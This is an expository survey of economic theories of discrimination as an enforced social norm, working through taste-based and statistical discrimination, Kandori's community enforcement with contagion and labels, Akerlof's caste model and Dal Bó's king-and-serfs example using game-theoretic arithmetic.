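# Discrimination as a Social Norm: How Communities Enforce It Through Coordination and Fear of Sanction

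## Discrimination without prejudice or statistical guesswork

In economics, discrimination means treating people differently because of the group they belong to when they are alike in every way that matters to a transaction. Economists have usually attributed it to dislike of the group or to beliefs about what its members can do. A smaller body of theory, drawing on game theory from the early 1990s, deals with discrimination that has neither source. In these models, people treat outsiders worse because they expect their own group to punish them if they do not.

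An employer may turn away an applicant from another group even though she has nothing against the group, knows that he can do the job, and would make money by hiring him. She does so because she expects her suppliers, customers and other workers to cut ties with her if she hires him. They may have nothing against the applicant's group either. Each of them may fear that the others would cut ties with anyone who kept dealing with her. The applicant then stays out of work although nobody involved holds a prejudice or a false belief.

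### Prejudice as a taste

The oldest economic theory of discrimination comes from Gary Becker's 1957 book. His Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker 1992), describes the theory's discrimination coefficient, which allows employers, workers and customers to have preferences about race, sex and other personal traits. Discrimination that arises from such preferences is called taste-based. In the simple version presented in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann 2012), black and white workers are equally productive, but an employer's satisfaction equals her profit minus a fixed amount *d* for every black worker she employs. She is therefore indifferent between black and white workers when the white wage exceeds the black wage by *d*. If white workers earn 20 an hour and black workers 18, an employer whose *d* is 3 hires only white workers, and one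 whose *d* is 1 hires only black workers.

An employer of this kind loses money whenever she passes over an equally productive and cheaper black worker. Becker made this point in 1993, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation. Kenneth Arrow used it as an objection, first in 1972 and later in *What Has Economics to Say about Racial Discrimination?* (1998). Employers with little or no prejudice make more profit, so they expand, and their demand for black workers raises black wages. If enough employers have no aversion at all, the wage gap falls to zero in the long run. The prejudiced employers who survive have all-white workforces and no cost advantage. By this reasoning, competition should eliminate wage discrimination, so a theory of lasting discrimination must explain what prevents this.

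Becker himself answered that employers matter less than workers and customers. A shop gains nothing by hiring black sales staff if its customers avoid them, and Becker saw no reason for competition to remove this kind of prejudice unless the economy could support enough efficient segregated firms. Other economists pointed to the cost of looking for work. In a 1995 model by Dan Black, some firms refuse to hire black workers, so a black worker who turns down an offer must expect a longer search for the next one. Unprejudiced firms therefore offer him less. When Lang and Lehmann tried numbers in this model, they got a wage gap of 10 percent with only 10 percent of firms prejudiced. But to match black workers' longer spells of unemployment, they needed firms that would not hire black workers to account for at least a quarter of job offers, and probably a good deal more. The model also doesn't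 fully escape Arrow's objection, since the prejudiced firms still earn less and enough unprejudiced newcomers would drive them out.

### Group membership as evidence

Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. An employer cares only about how productive a worker is, cannot observe it directly, and uses the worker's group as a clue. Edmund Phelps proposed the idea in 1972. In the version that Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, presents, the employer sees a test score equal to the worker's true productivity plus random noise, and estimates productivity as a weighted average:

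estimate = *w* × (worker's score) + (1 − *w*) × (average of the worker's group)

The weight *w* is the variance of productivity within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, so a noisier test means a smaller *w*. Suppose two groups both average 100, but the test is less reliable for the second, so *w* is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A score of 120 then gives an estimate of 116 for a worker from the first group and 110 for a worker from the second. At a score of 80 the order reverses, with estimates of 84 and 90. Workers from different groups with the same score receive different wages, though the two groups earn the same on average as long as pay equals estimated productivity. If the groups do differ in average productivity, the formula also gives a lower estimate to every member of the group with the lower average, unless the test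 is perfectly accurate.

Phelps took the differences between groups as given. Arrow showed in 1973 that employers' beliefs could create them, and Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, applied the idea to promotion to better jobs. In their model, workers differ at first only in group membership and in the personal cost of acquiring a skill, and the distribution of costs is the same in both groups. Each worker decides whether to train. The employer then sees an imperfect signal of skill, such as an interview, and gives the demanding job to those whose signal meets a standard. If she believes that few members of a group have trained, she sets a higher standard for that group. Training is then less likely to get them the job, so fewer of them train, and her belief turns out to be correct. For some distributions of costs, a high-training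 and a low-training outcome are both possible, and one group may be stuck in the low one while the other is in the high one.

Arrow's mechanism resembles a norm because self-confirming expectations keep the disadvantaged group down. But in Coate and Loury's model, the groups have different skills by the time of hiring, and the employer responds, correctly on average, to that difference. In the earlier case of the employer who fears her own community, the groups never diverge. If there were a perfect test of ability, an employer in Coate and Loury's model would promote exactly the skilled workers in each group, both groups would have the same reason to train, and the self-fulfilling belief would collapse. The employer who fears her community would learn nothing new from the test and would go on refusing.

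### Discrimination as a norm

In 2020, the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager criticised economists for considering only taste-based and statistical discrimination and missing what sociologists call institutional discrimination, in which people treat others differently because they follow organisational rules or the law. In her survey, Onuchic takes up this criticism and gathers the economic theories that come closest to answering it. She separates theories about formal rules, such as a firm's promotion policy, from theories about social norms. She writes that the norm models rely "only" on coordination, not on beliefs about anyone's underlying ability, but she does not claim that they capture all that sociologists mean by institutional discrimination.

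A social norm, as Young (2015) defines it in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, is a pattern of behaviour in a group that each member wants to follow when she expects the others to follow it. He stresses that norms are self-enforcing at the group level and that the same situation could usually support a different norm. He means the definition to cover everything from table manners to strong moral duties. The expectations behind a norm can differ greatly from private opinion. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study in which every landlord questioned was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

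Several things can hold a norm in place, and Young names four:

- Coordination. Someone who uses words in an unusual sense fails to make himself understood, and nobody has to punish him.
- Social pressure. Where a norm runs against a person's immediate interest, the prospect of disapproval, ostracism or lost status keeps her to it. Young's examples include duelling and foot binding as well as useful forms of cooperation.
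- Signalling. People read a departure from the norm as a sign of something bad about the person, as when a politician leaves off a flag pin.
- Reference points. People copy a common benchmark to save themselves a decision. Many Americans went on retiring at 65 long after the pension rules had stopped rewarding it.

Most real norms draw on more than one of these. Turning away a profitable worker goes against the employer's immediate interest, so social pressure is the natural explanation to consider. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen distinguish sanctions by how much the person applying them loses. Avoiding a man whose conduct has shown him to be unreliable costs nothing and may save money, but refusing to deal with a woman who is still a good trading partner is expensive, and anyone who does it needs a reason. One possible reason is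 second-order punishment, the punishment of those who fail to punish. Posner and Rasmusen cite the old Corsican rules of vengeance, under which the community ostracised any man unwilling to avenge an injury.

### Equilibrium and repeated play

Economists use game theory to work out when such threats are self-sustaining. A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete plan, including what she will do if something unexpected happens. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. An equilibrium may be unfair or inefficient, and everyone might prefer a different one.

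The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two partners each choose whether to cooperate, say by delivering good work, or to defect by cheating. In each pair of payoffs below, the row player's comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partners meet once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both with 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

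Repeated play changes the answer if the partners care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 now if it comes next period and 1.62 if it comes two periods ahead. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end before the next meeting.

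Suppose both partners plan to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect forever. A partner who follows the plan receives 2 in every period, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) in total. If she cheats, she gets 4 today and 0 in every later period. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and cheating 4, but at δ = 0.3 cooperating is worth only about 2.9, so cooperation fails. The partners would also carry out the threat, because once each expects the other to defect, a player who cooperated alone would get −1 instead of 0.

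The punishment can be milder if the players are more patient. Cheating brings an extra 2 today, and each player loses 2 in every period of mutual defection afterwards. One period of punishment is never enough, since a loss tomorrow weighs less than an equal gain today. Two periods suffice when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. Cooperation breaks down in this game if both partners can foresee their last meeting. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the final round, so both will. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

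The folk theorem generalises the example. If players are patient enough, they can sustain as an equilibrium almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. In the example that payoff is 0, because a player who always defects never gets less.

"Almost any pattern" includes very unequal ones. For example, both partners could cooperate in the first period, the row player could cheat in the second while the other still cooperates, and they could alternate this way forever, with permanent mutual defection if either breaks the pattern. The row player averages 3 a period and the other averages 0.5. When δ is 0.9, neither gains by deviating, even though the players are identical and an even split was available. The theorem does not determine which player gets the better position. Onuchic likewise finds that economic theories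 of discrimination in general do little to explain why one group rather than another comes off worse.

### From two partners to a group

The same arithmetic applies to the employer. Suppose hiring the outsider would bring her a one-time extra profit of *g*, but her own group would refuse to deal with her from the next period on, costing her *b* per period. She turns the applicant away if *g* is no greater than *b*δ/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that threshold is nine times *b*, so she may turn away even a very profitable hire.

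Arrow's objection is that competition removes discriminators, because employers who hire without regard to group earn more. A sanction of this size removes that advantage. Lang and Lehmann acknowledge in a footnote that discrimination may persist if people who fail to discriminate, or who fail to sanction those who break the norm, become targets of discrimination themselves. They add that a firm that hires a black worker may then have trouble recruiting white ones, in which case unprejudiced newcomers have no reason to enter the market. They also note that enforcement in the United States was historically often violent.

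The weak point is the assumption that the group will carry out its threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim punishes the cheat, whom he will meet again. But the employer has cheated nobody, her suppliers would lose a good customer by dropping her, and many of the people she deals with later may never have heard of the hire. Economists have three main accounts of why she might still have reason to conform. Michihiro Kandori's 1992 model of community enforcement shows how people can have an incentive to punish someone who did them no harm. Peyton Young treats norms as conventions, which people follow because precedent leads them to expect that others will. In Douglas Bernheim's 1994 account, people conform because they want others to think well of them and departing from the norm would count against them.

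## How a community of strangers can punish: Kandori's 1992 model

Two partners who meet every period can hold each other to a bargain by threatening to end it. But most people deal with many others and see any one of them only occasionally. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) extended the folk theorem to people who keep changing partners. He studied community enforcement, in which people other than the victim punish a wrongdoer. Suppliers would be doing this if they stopped dealing with an employer because she hired an outsider.

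### The setting

The model has two groups of equal size, such as the buyers and sellers in a market. In every period, each buyer is randomly matched with a seller, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once before being matched again. The payoffs can be the same as for the fixed pair: 2 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator. Everyone has the same discount factor δ.

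Private revenge deters very little in such a market. Suppose people recognise each other, and a victim's only response is to defect whenever he meets the cheat again. With 100 people on each side, the two meet once in 100 periods on average. The cheat gains an extra 2 today and loses 2 at each later meeting, so the threat deters him only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which requires a δ of at least about 0.99. If the same two people met every period, a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

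Other people must therefore do the punishing, and they need to know whom to punish. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, describes how this problem repeats. The cheat's next partner has to learn that he cheated. If she lets him off, her own later partners have to learn that she failed to punish him, and so on without end. Kandori offered two solutions. One relies only on personal experience, and the other gives everyone a visible label.

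### Contagion

Suppose people cannot recognise their partners and never hear what happened in other pairs. Kandori has them all follow a contagion strategy, in which each person cooperates until they meet a defection and then defects against everyone. Someone who cheats first also goes on defecting. The victim defects against later partners, who then defect against theirs, and the defection spreads until nobody is left for the original cheat to exploit.

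The strategy has to give people an incentive not to defect first, and an incentive to defect in later trades once someone has defected against them. Both incentives are easy to calculate in a market with two buyers, Ann and Bea, and two sellers, Carl and Dan.

Suppose Carl cheats Ann and gets 4. In the next period both of them defect. Half the time they meet each other again, get 0 each, and the defection does not spread. Otherwise Carl cheats Bea for another 4 while Ann cheats Dan, and from then on all four defect and earn nothing. Overall, cheating is worth 8/(2 − δ) to Carl and staying honest is worth 2/(1 − δ), so honesty is at least as good if δ is 2/3 or more. The requirement is stricter than for a fixed pair because Carl may find a second victim before everyone is defecting.

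Ann's choice is less obvious, because Carl has cheated her but she knows that Bea and Dan are still honest. If she defects in the next period, as the strategy requires, she has an even chance of getting 0 against Carl or 4 against Dan, for an expected payoff of 2. If she cooperates, she has an even chance of getting −1 or 2, for an expected payoff of only 0.5. But cooperating slows the contagion. If she meets Dan and cooperates, he will still be honest a period later, and she may be able to exploit him then. That possibility is worth δ to her today, which is less than the 1.5 she gains by defecting at once. She therefore defects, and Carl has good reason to fear that she will.

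With other payoffs, Ann would not pass the defection on. Suppose the payoff from cheating an honest partner is only 2.2 and the victim loses only 0.1. If δ is 0.9, defecting at once is worth 0.15 more to Ann than cooperating, but slowing the contagion is worth almost 0.5, so she would rather cooperate for a while. If the victim's loss goes back up to 1, defecting at once gains her 0.6 and she passes the defection on.

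Kandori needed this payoff condition. As Pei (2023) states the theorem in *Lecture 16*, the contagion strategy is an equilibrium, even after someone has cheated, if players are patient and the loss from cooperating with a defector is large enough relative to the gain from cheating and the number of players. Ann has to be afraid of meeting Carl while she is cooperating. She would seldom meet him in a big market, so the loss has to be bigger to make up for the lower risk. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

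Population size matters less for Carl's side of the problem. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that the number of defectors grows exponentially at first. If it roughly doubles each period, defection takes about ten periods to spread through a community of a thousand people and about twenty to spread through a community of a million. The patience people need to avoid starting a defection therefore rises only slowly with the size of the community.

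### Labels

Contagion punishes the innocent along with the guilty, whereas Kandori's other method directs punishment at the wrongdoer. Everyone carries a label that partners can see and that a fixed rule updates based on past conduct. Kandori's examples are a reputation, a membership and a licence. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite studied the same idea, which they called social status, in populations so large that one person's conduct has no effect on the whole.

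*Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* (Ahn and Suominen, 1999) describes how it works. Partners see each other's labels before they act. Their actions and current labels then determine their new labels. Economists call this local information processing because nobody needs to know anything about the rest of the population.

Kandori proved that the folk theorem also holds for communities whose members carry labels. If people are patient enough, they can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Each person's label records how many periods of punishment they still have to undergo. Anyone who departs from the prescribed behaviour, including by failing to punish someone whose label calls for it, starts a new term of punishment.

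A label with only two values, clean and marked, is enough for the prisoner's dilemma used here. The rule prescribes the following behaviour:

| | Partner is clean | Partner is marked |
|---|---|---|
| **You are clean** | Both cooperate | You defect, partner cooperates |
| **You are marked** | You cooperate, partner defects | Both defect |

Whoever follows the table has a clean label in the next period, and whoever departs from it has a marked one.

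If a clean person cheats a clean partner, she gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. In the next period she has to cooperate while her partner defects, so she gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. She stays honest if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

A marked person may be tempted to refuse his punishment. By defecting he gets 0 instead of −1, but he stays marked for another period and loses 3 then. He accepts the punishment if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The punisher has an immediate incentive to punish, because she gets 4 instead of 2 by defecting against someone who cooperates. After one period the offender is no longer marked and cooperation resumes.

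*Social norms and choice* (Hasker, 2007) sets out Kandori's strategy for a similar game. In this strategy, the punishment lasts two periods and the offender "repents" by cooperating while his partners defect.

As Jindani explains, Kandori assumed that the game offers some way of rewarding people who carry out punishments. The assumption is needed because Kandori allowed for very general ways of matching people, so an innocent person might meet one marked partner after another. If she lost out every time she punished, she might be better off marked herself, and would stop punishing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the marked partner rewards the punisher by cooperating.

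A supplier who drops a good customer gets no such reward, but the threat of a label can still make him accept an occasional loss. Suppose he would earn the usual 2 by dealing with a marked employer and 0 by refusing. Dealing with her would mark him too, which would lower his payoff by 3 in the next period. At δ = 0.9, that loss is equivalent to 2.7 today, more than the 2 he gives up by refusing, so he refuses even if he has no view about what the employer did. The threat of marking him for dealing with her is second-order punishment, and the label rule provides it without a separate mechanism.

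Employers and suppliers also choose whom they deal with, and Kandori's strategy can fail when people have that choice. A marked person is an attractive partner because anyone clean can take 4 from her instead of 2. Hasker constructs a case with two people on each side, three of whom have just broken the rule. Clean people get first choice of partner. One of the three is matched with the only clean person on the other side, and if she breaks the rule again, she will not have to face him next time. With Hasker's payoffs, she is better off breaking it again, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. Hasker fixes the strategy by forgiving anyone who meets a more recent offender. With this change and a harsher schedule of punishments, he proves a folk theorem for any way of matching people, including free choice.

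### Who keeps the record

Kandori took the labels as given. In his conclusion, which Jindani quotes, he said that perhaps the most important question he had left unanswered was how a community would transmit this information.

An observer can't tell from a defection alone whether it is an offence or a punishment. That depends on whether the other person deserved it, which depends in turn on what that person had done to earlier partners and whether those partners had deserved it, so the history needed to judge a single act keeps getting longer.

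Jindani solves this by letting each person deal with at least three partners in the same period. An observer can then compare how someone treated a partner with how most others treated that partner. A person stands out by cooperating with someone the others were punishing, or by punishing someone the others were treating well. People punish those who stood out in the recent past. In the prisoner's dilemma they need to look back only one period, and they never have to find out why the majority acted as it did.

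The method survives occasional slips and a small share of people who act at random, but it fails if the only errors are errors of observation. Someone who sees a neighbour break the norm will then assume that she misread the situation, that nobody else saw it, and that she would stand out if she punished him. Jindani shows that the equilibrium holds again when people sometimes slip and misreadings are rarer than slips.

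Some markets pay a central record-keeper to maintain traders' labels. A trader's eBay rating is one such label, and Wolitzky describes a problem with it that the theory leaves out. Buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a cheated buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Sellers tended to rate buyers soon after buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers retaliate, and now only sellers carry ratings from their trades.

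Other communities rely on gossip. In Ahn and Suominen's model, each buyer watches a few other trades and passes on what he knows about sellers. Only sellers who cheated suffer, and as the market grows, each buyer needs contact with a smaller fraction of the other buyers to keep every seller honest. But if these contacts cost money to maintain and the market is large, some sellers must supply bad goods, because buyers wouldn't pay for warnings if no one cheated.

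Later work studies records that are incomplete or controlled by the people they describe. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets people decide whether to disclose evidence of their past actions. He finds that a longer expected life in the community does not always increase cooperation. At intermediate lengths, people can sustain some cooperation if their actions are substitutes, meaning that one person's cooperation makes the other's less valuable, but none if they are complements. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each person plays once when young and once when old, and the second partner sees only a one-bit label about what happened the first time.

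### Mistakes, and people who always cheat

Kandori proposed a test of robustness called global stability. An equilibrium passes if, after any sequence of mistakes, people's prospects eventually return to what they were before. His label equilibrium passes, but the contagion strategy fails because one person's mistake ends cooperation permanently.

Glenn Ellison improved on Kandori's model in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In his version, everyone sees a random number at the end of each period, and if it falls in a certain range, they all ignore the past and cooperate again. The possibility of this amnesty makes contagion a weaker deterrent to cheating, but it also leaves a victim with less to gain by slowing the contagion down. Ellison showed that if players are patient, the chance of an amnesty can be set so that they still have reason not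 to cheat and victims still have reason to punish.

Pei's presentation of the reasoning starts with a probability at which a person is indifferent between cheating and not cheating when everyone else is honest. Once some people are already defecting, one more defector does less additional damage, because many of the people he would cause to defect would have done so anyway. So someone who has encountered a defection strictly prefers to defect against others in turn.

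With payoffs of 2.2 and −0.1, Ann preferred to keep quiet. An amnesty with an 80 percent chance of occurring each period changes that, because slowing the contagion is then worth only about 0.1 to her, less than the 0.15 she gains by defecting at once. Carl still prefers to stay honest.

Patient people can then cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma, without the large loss that Kandori required. Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. People treat the calendar as several separate games played in turn, so a defection on one date affects only, say, every tenth date after it. He showed that cooperation with amnesties survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

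The noise in that result consists of independent slips, but a person who always defects sets off the contagion again after every amnesty. Ahn and Suominen report that Ellison himself recognized that a single "insane" player of this kind can destroy the good equilibrium for everyone. Someone who has met many defections may also conclude that the community is full of such players, and then an amnesty gives her no reason to start cooperating again.

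Wolitzky bases his case against the contagion models on this weakness. He reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, which assumes that each person has a small, independent chance of being a type who always defects. If people are anonymous and the population is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to what they would be if everyone defected, however patient people are.

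The proof compares two communities, one of which has one more permanent defector than the other. In a large population, both numbers of defectors are about equally likely. If an ordinary person always defects, the others experience exactly what they would have experienced with one more permanent defector, so her choice hardly changes how they behave on average. She gains something in every period and loses almost nothing in the future. In equilibrium, therefore, ordinary people must almost always be defecting already.

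Letting people recognise each other helps pairs who meet often, because they can go back to private revenge. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, show that cooperation still collapses when each person is active all the time and meets any particular partner rarely. Each meeting reveals only whether one person cooperated, so keeping track of a thousand people takes roughly a thousand periods. At δ = 0.99, a payoff a thousand periods away is worth about one 23,000th of its value now, so a punishment that distant will not deter anyone.

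Cooperation returns in their model if partners can tell each other, before they act, what they think of everyone else in the community. Each meeting then passes on a great deal of information instead of a single fact. Wolitzky concludes that community enforcement in practice needs "personalized sanctions that rely on extensive information and communication". His theorems do not rule out labels as such. They do not cover the case in which each person sees what her next partner did most recently, and that kind of information can sometimes support cooperation even in an infinite population.

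Sanctions that depend on gossip will work best where gossip travels. Wolitzky discusses a 2005 study by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty of schools in rural western Kenya. In areas with a greater mix of ethnic groups, schools had less money and worse facilities, and school committees were less likely to press parents who had fallen behind on their fees. Miguel and Gugerty explain this by arguing that dense networks of information and mutual favours exist within ethnic groups but not between them. Wolitzky notes that they assume this difference in their formal model rather than deriving it. The minutes of the committee meetings do show fewer sanctions where groups mixed, as their explanation predicts.

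Even when people have good information about each other, a deal between two honest partners sometimes fails by bad luck. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models this problem. Later partners see each person's record of successes and failures but cannot tell what caused a failure. Among strategies in which no pair passes up an outcome both would prefer, the best is a tolerant form of contagion, in which a failure turns a cooperator into a permanent defector only with some probability.

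Noise harms this arrangement more than a fixed partnership, because innocent people who meet a defector also end up with a failure on their record. If one honest deal in nine fails, cooperation is impossible once the extra gain from cheating reaches half the payoff from mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, both the extra gain and the cooperative payoff are 2, so any noise makes cooperation impossible. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better at policing low-stakes dealings, while fixed partnerships do better when there is a lot to gain by cheating.

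### When punishing costs the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, a punisher always gains something immediately. A supplier who has to drop a good customer loses that customer's business. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study this harder kind of game, without labels or communication.

Their example is a market in which sellers choose high or low effort and buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product. The expensive product gives a buyer a payoff of 2 if the seller chose high effort and −1 if he chose low effort, while the cheap one gives her 1 or 0. Low effort is easier for sellers. Suppose one of ten sellers cheats a buyer in the first period. The contagion strategy tells her to buy the cheap product from then on. But the other nine sellers are still honest, so she expects 1.7 from the expensive product in the next period and only 0.9 from the cheap one. Buying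 the cheap one would also turn another honest seller against buyers. She has no reason to punish, now or later, however patient she is, so the simple contagion strategy cannot sustain cooperation in this market.

Deb and González-Díaz get around the problem by delaying the punishment. The market opens with a long trust-building phase in which sellers make an effort and buyers who meet a cheat carry on as if nothing had happened. When the phase ends, those buyers stop buying the expensive product. By then each of them believes that the seller began cheating in the first period and has cheated nearly all the other buyers, who are about to stop as well, so it makes sense for her to stop too. In a second phase, buyers put up with low effort for a while before normal trade begins. This phase deals with the unlikely case of a buyer who met the same cheat every time and so knows that she was his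 only victim.

The result shows that people can have a reason to punish others, even at a loss to themselves, when they expect everyone else to join in. But they must agree on when the game began and how long each phase lasts, and Jindani observes that in a community such as a town, it is unclear when the game began. A label rule doesn't need this shared calendar, but somebody still has to keep track of the labels.

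### The content of the norm

In Kandori's theorem, the rule a community enforces can prescribe almost any behaviour. A label records whether a person followed that rule.

Suppose the rule in the earlier example now requires members of a group to cooperate with each other and refuse to deal with outsiders. Anyone who deals with an outsider is marked for one period, and other members treat her as they would treat a cheat. Suppose also that dealing with an outsider would bring a member an extra 2. She would lose 3 in the next period, so she turns the outsider away if δ is at least 2/3, the same condition that kept her honest with her own group. The rule works without prejudice or false beliefs. Each member gives up 2 whenever an outsider comes along, and they would all be better off without the rule.

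The theorem covers only mutually beneficial outcomes, which give each player more than the others could force on her. This restriction does not protect the outsider, because he is not one of the players whose agreement the rule requires. It also does not guarantee the players equal shares. Pedro Dal Bó later showed that community enforcement can support highly unequal payoffs that two fixed partners could never sustain.

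## Caste rules, kings and serfs: how sanctions can uphold unequal treatment

In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, George Akerlof (1976) explains caste by a rule that anyone who breaks the caste code is cast out of the community. The community also casts out anyone who fails to treat an outcaste as the code requires. This second-order punishment gives even people who don't dislike the lower castes a reason to shun a neighbour who has hired from one.

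Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* examines how real economies depart from the standard model of perfect competition, in which people are as well off as their tastes and abilities allow. Under caste, unlike in that model, a legal trade between two people changes how others treat them afterwards. In Akerlof's account, an employer who gives a skilled job to a capable low-caste worker at a low wage loses her customers, because they would become outcastes themselves if they kept buying from her. By Arrow's reasoning, she would instead earn more than her rivals and expand. McAdams (1995), in *Cooperation and Conflict*, quotes Akerlof's conclusion that the caste system's predictions become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" whatever individuals' tastes may be.

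Applying the rule requires information about partners, their partners' partners, and so on without end, the same information that Kandori's labels summarise. Choy (2016), in *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation*, argues that Akerlof's model therefore describes societies where a central institution gathers this information and punishes offenders.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

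A made-up village shows how such a code holds and where it might give way. Ten households each make a different good, and each household uses all ten, including its own. Under the caste code, each good is worth 1 to each household, so every household gets 10 per period. A household that breaks the code can give each job to whoever does it best, which raises the value of its good to 1.25. But households that obey the code refuse to trade with rule-breakers, who can then trade only with each other.

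| Households that have left | Each one that left gets | Each one that stayed gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | – |

If one household abandons the code alone, its payoff falls from 10 to 1.25. A neighbour who kept trading with it would have two goods worth 2.5 in total, instead of the nine goods worth 9 he could have by shunning it. Nobody gains by abandoning the code alone, so obedience is an equilibrium, even though each of the ten households would get 12.5 if they all abandoned it together.

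A coalition could bring down the code without including every household. If four households leave together, each gets only 5, half its former income. But a fifth household now gets 6 by staying and 6.25 by joining them, so it leaves too. That makes leaving still more attractive to the sixth, and the rest follow. Finding the first four is difficult because each would prefer to let others go first, and a household that leaves alone ends up with 1.25.

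### What a partial boycott costs

In practice, some people will always trade with an outcaste, if only because they are outcastes themselves. McAdams considers the objection that a rule-breaker needs only enough such partners to escape harm, and that a few early violations might then make the norm collapse. Akerlof answered this objection in a 1985 paper, using a model by Peter Diamond in which traders have to search for each other. In this model, a boycott hurts its target even if many people ignore it.

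Suppose a trader has an even chance of finding a willing partner in each period, so she searches for two periods on average. If half of all traders boycott her for breaking the norm, her chance drops to a quarter and the search takes four periods on average. If each period costs 1, she spends 2 more on every trade. She also bargains from a weaker position, because a deal saves her another search costing 4 but saves her partner only 2. If they divide the total saving of 6 equally, she has to give him 1. Breaking the norm therefore costs her 3 per trade, and she will do it only if it brings in more than that.

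The legal scholar Richard Epstein objects that the argument works only if boycotters hide their intentions, and that rule-breakers could advertise their willingness to trade with anyone. McAdams replies that advertising doesn't bring back the lost customers, and that search takes longer when there are fewer willing partners nearby, even if everyone knows who they are. Epstein also argues that segregation in the American South depended on violence. McAdams concedes that norms could not have produced discrimination on that scale without private violence and state law, but he expects norms to sustain some discrimination without either.

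Opponents of discrimination can organise boycotts too. According to McAdams, people still benefit from discriminating as long as opponents penalise discriminators less than discriminators penalise everyone else. That depends mainly on each side's size and wealth, which in the United States favours white boycotters over black ones.

McAdams finds a more serious gap in Akerlof's account. Akerlof assumes that some people will boycott rule-breakers but doesn't explain why they would do so at a loss to themselves. The economist Jennifer Roback had noticed that people in his model lose nothing by imposing sanctions. She proposed that people enjoy conforming and seeing others conform, but McAdams thinks this assumption itself needs explaining. He argues that people enforce the rules to gain esteem. White people raise their group's standing by keeping others down, and they reward each other with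 approval for taking part. This gives the enforcers a motive, but it no longer describes people who gain nothing from the outsider's low position and act only from fear of their neighbours.

### A king and three serfs

*Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2005) shows that enforcement does not require such a taste for status. Kandori had divided society into two groups and given everyone in a group the same payoff, so his communities could reach only outcomes that two fixed partners could also reach. Dal Bó drops both restrictions, so any number of pairs can meet and each person can have a different position. The model requires only that the chance of any two people meeting stays the same over time and does not depend on what they have done.

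If people in such a society are patient enough and can observe each other's conduct, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each person a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on her, which is again 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the theorem, an arrangement can therefore leave someone with an average payoff barely above 0, but not a negative one.

His main example has four people, who meet in random pairs. The payoffs are the same as earlier, except that cooperating with a defector now yields −3 instead of −1. One person is the king and always defects. The other three are serfs, who cooperate with everyone, including the king, as long as nobody has broken the norm. If anyone breaks it, all four defect forever.

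The king gets 4 in every period. A serf meets the king a third of the time and gets −3, and meets another serf two-thirds of the time and gets 2. His average is (−3 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1/3.

The hardest moment for a serf is a meeting with the king. By defecting he would get 0 instead of −3, a gain of 3 today, but he would lose his average of 1/3 in every later period. He obeys if

δ/(1 − δ) × 1/3 ≥ 3,

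which means that δ has to be at least 9/10. Cheating another serf would gain him only 2, so anyone patient enough to obey the king is also patient enough to be honest with his equals. The king has no reason to change his conduct, because he already gets the highest payoff in the game. And once someone has broken the norm, defecting is each person's best reply to everyone else's defection.

The king would do much worse with only one serf. If he always defected, the serf would get −3 in every period and would be better off defecting too. To keep the serf cooperating, the king must sometimes cooperate himself. If he does so with probability *p*, the serf gets 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 3/5. The king's payoff is 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so it must be less than 2.8.

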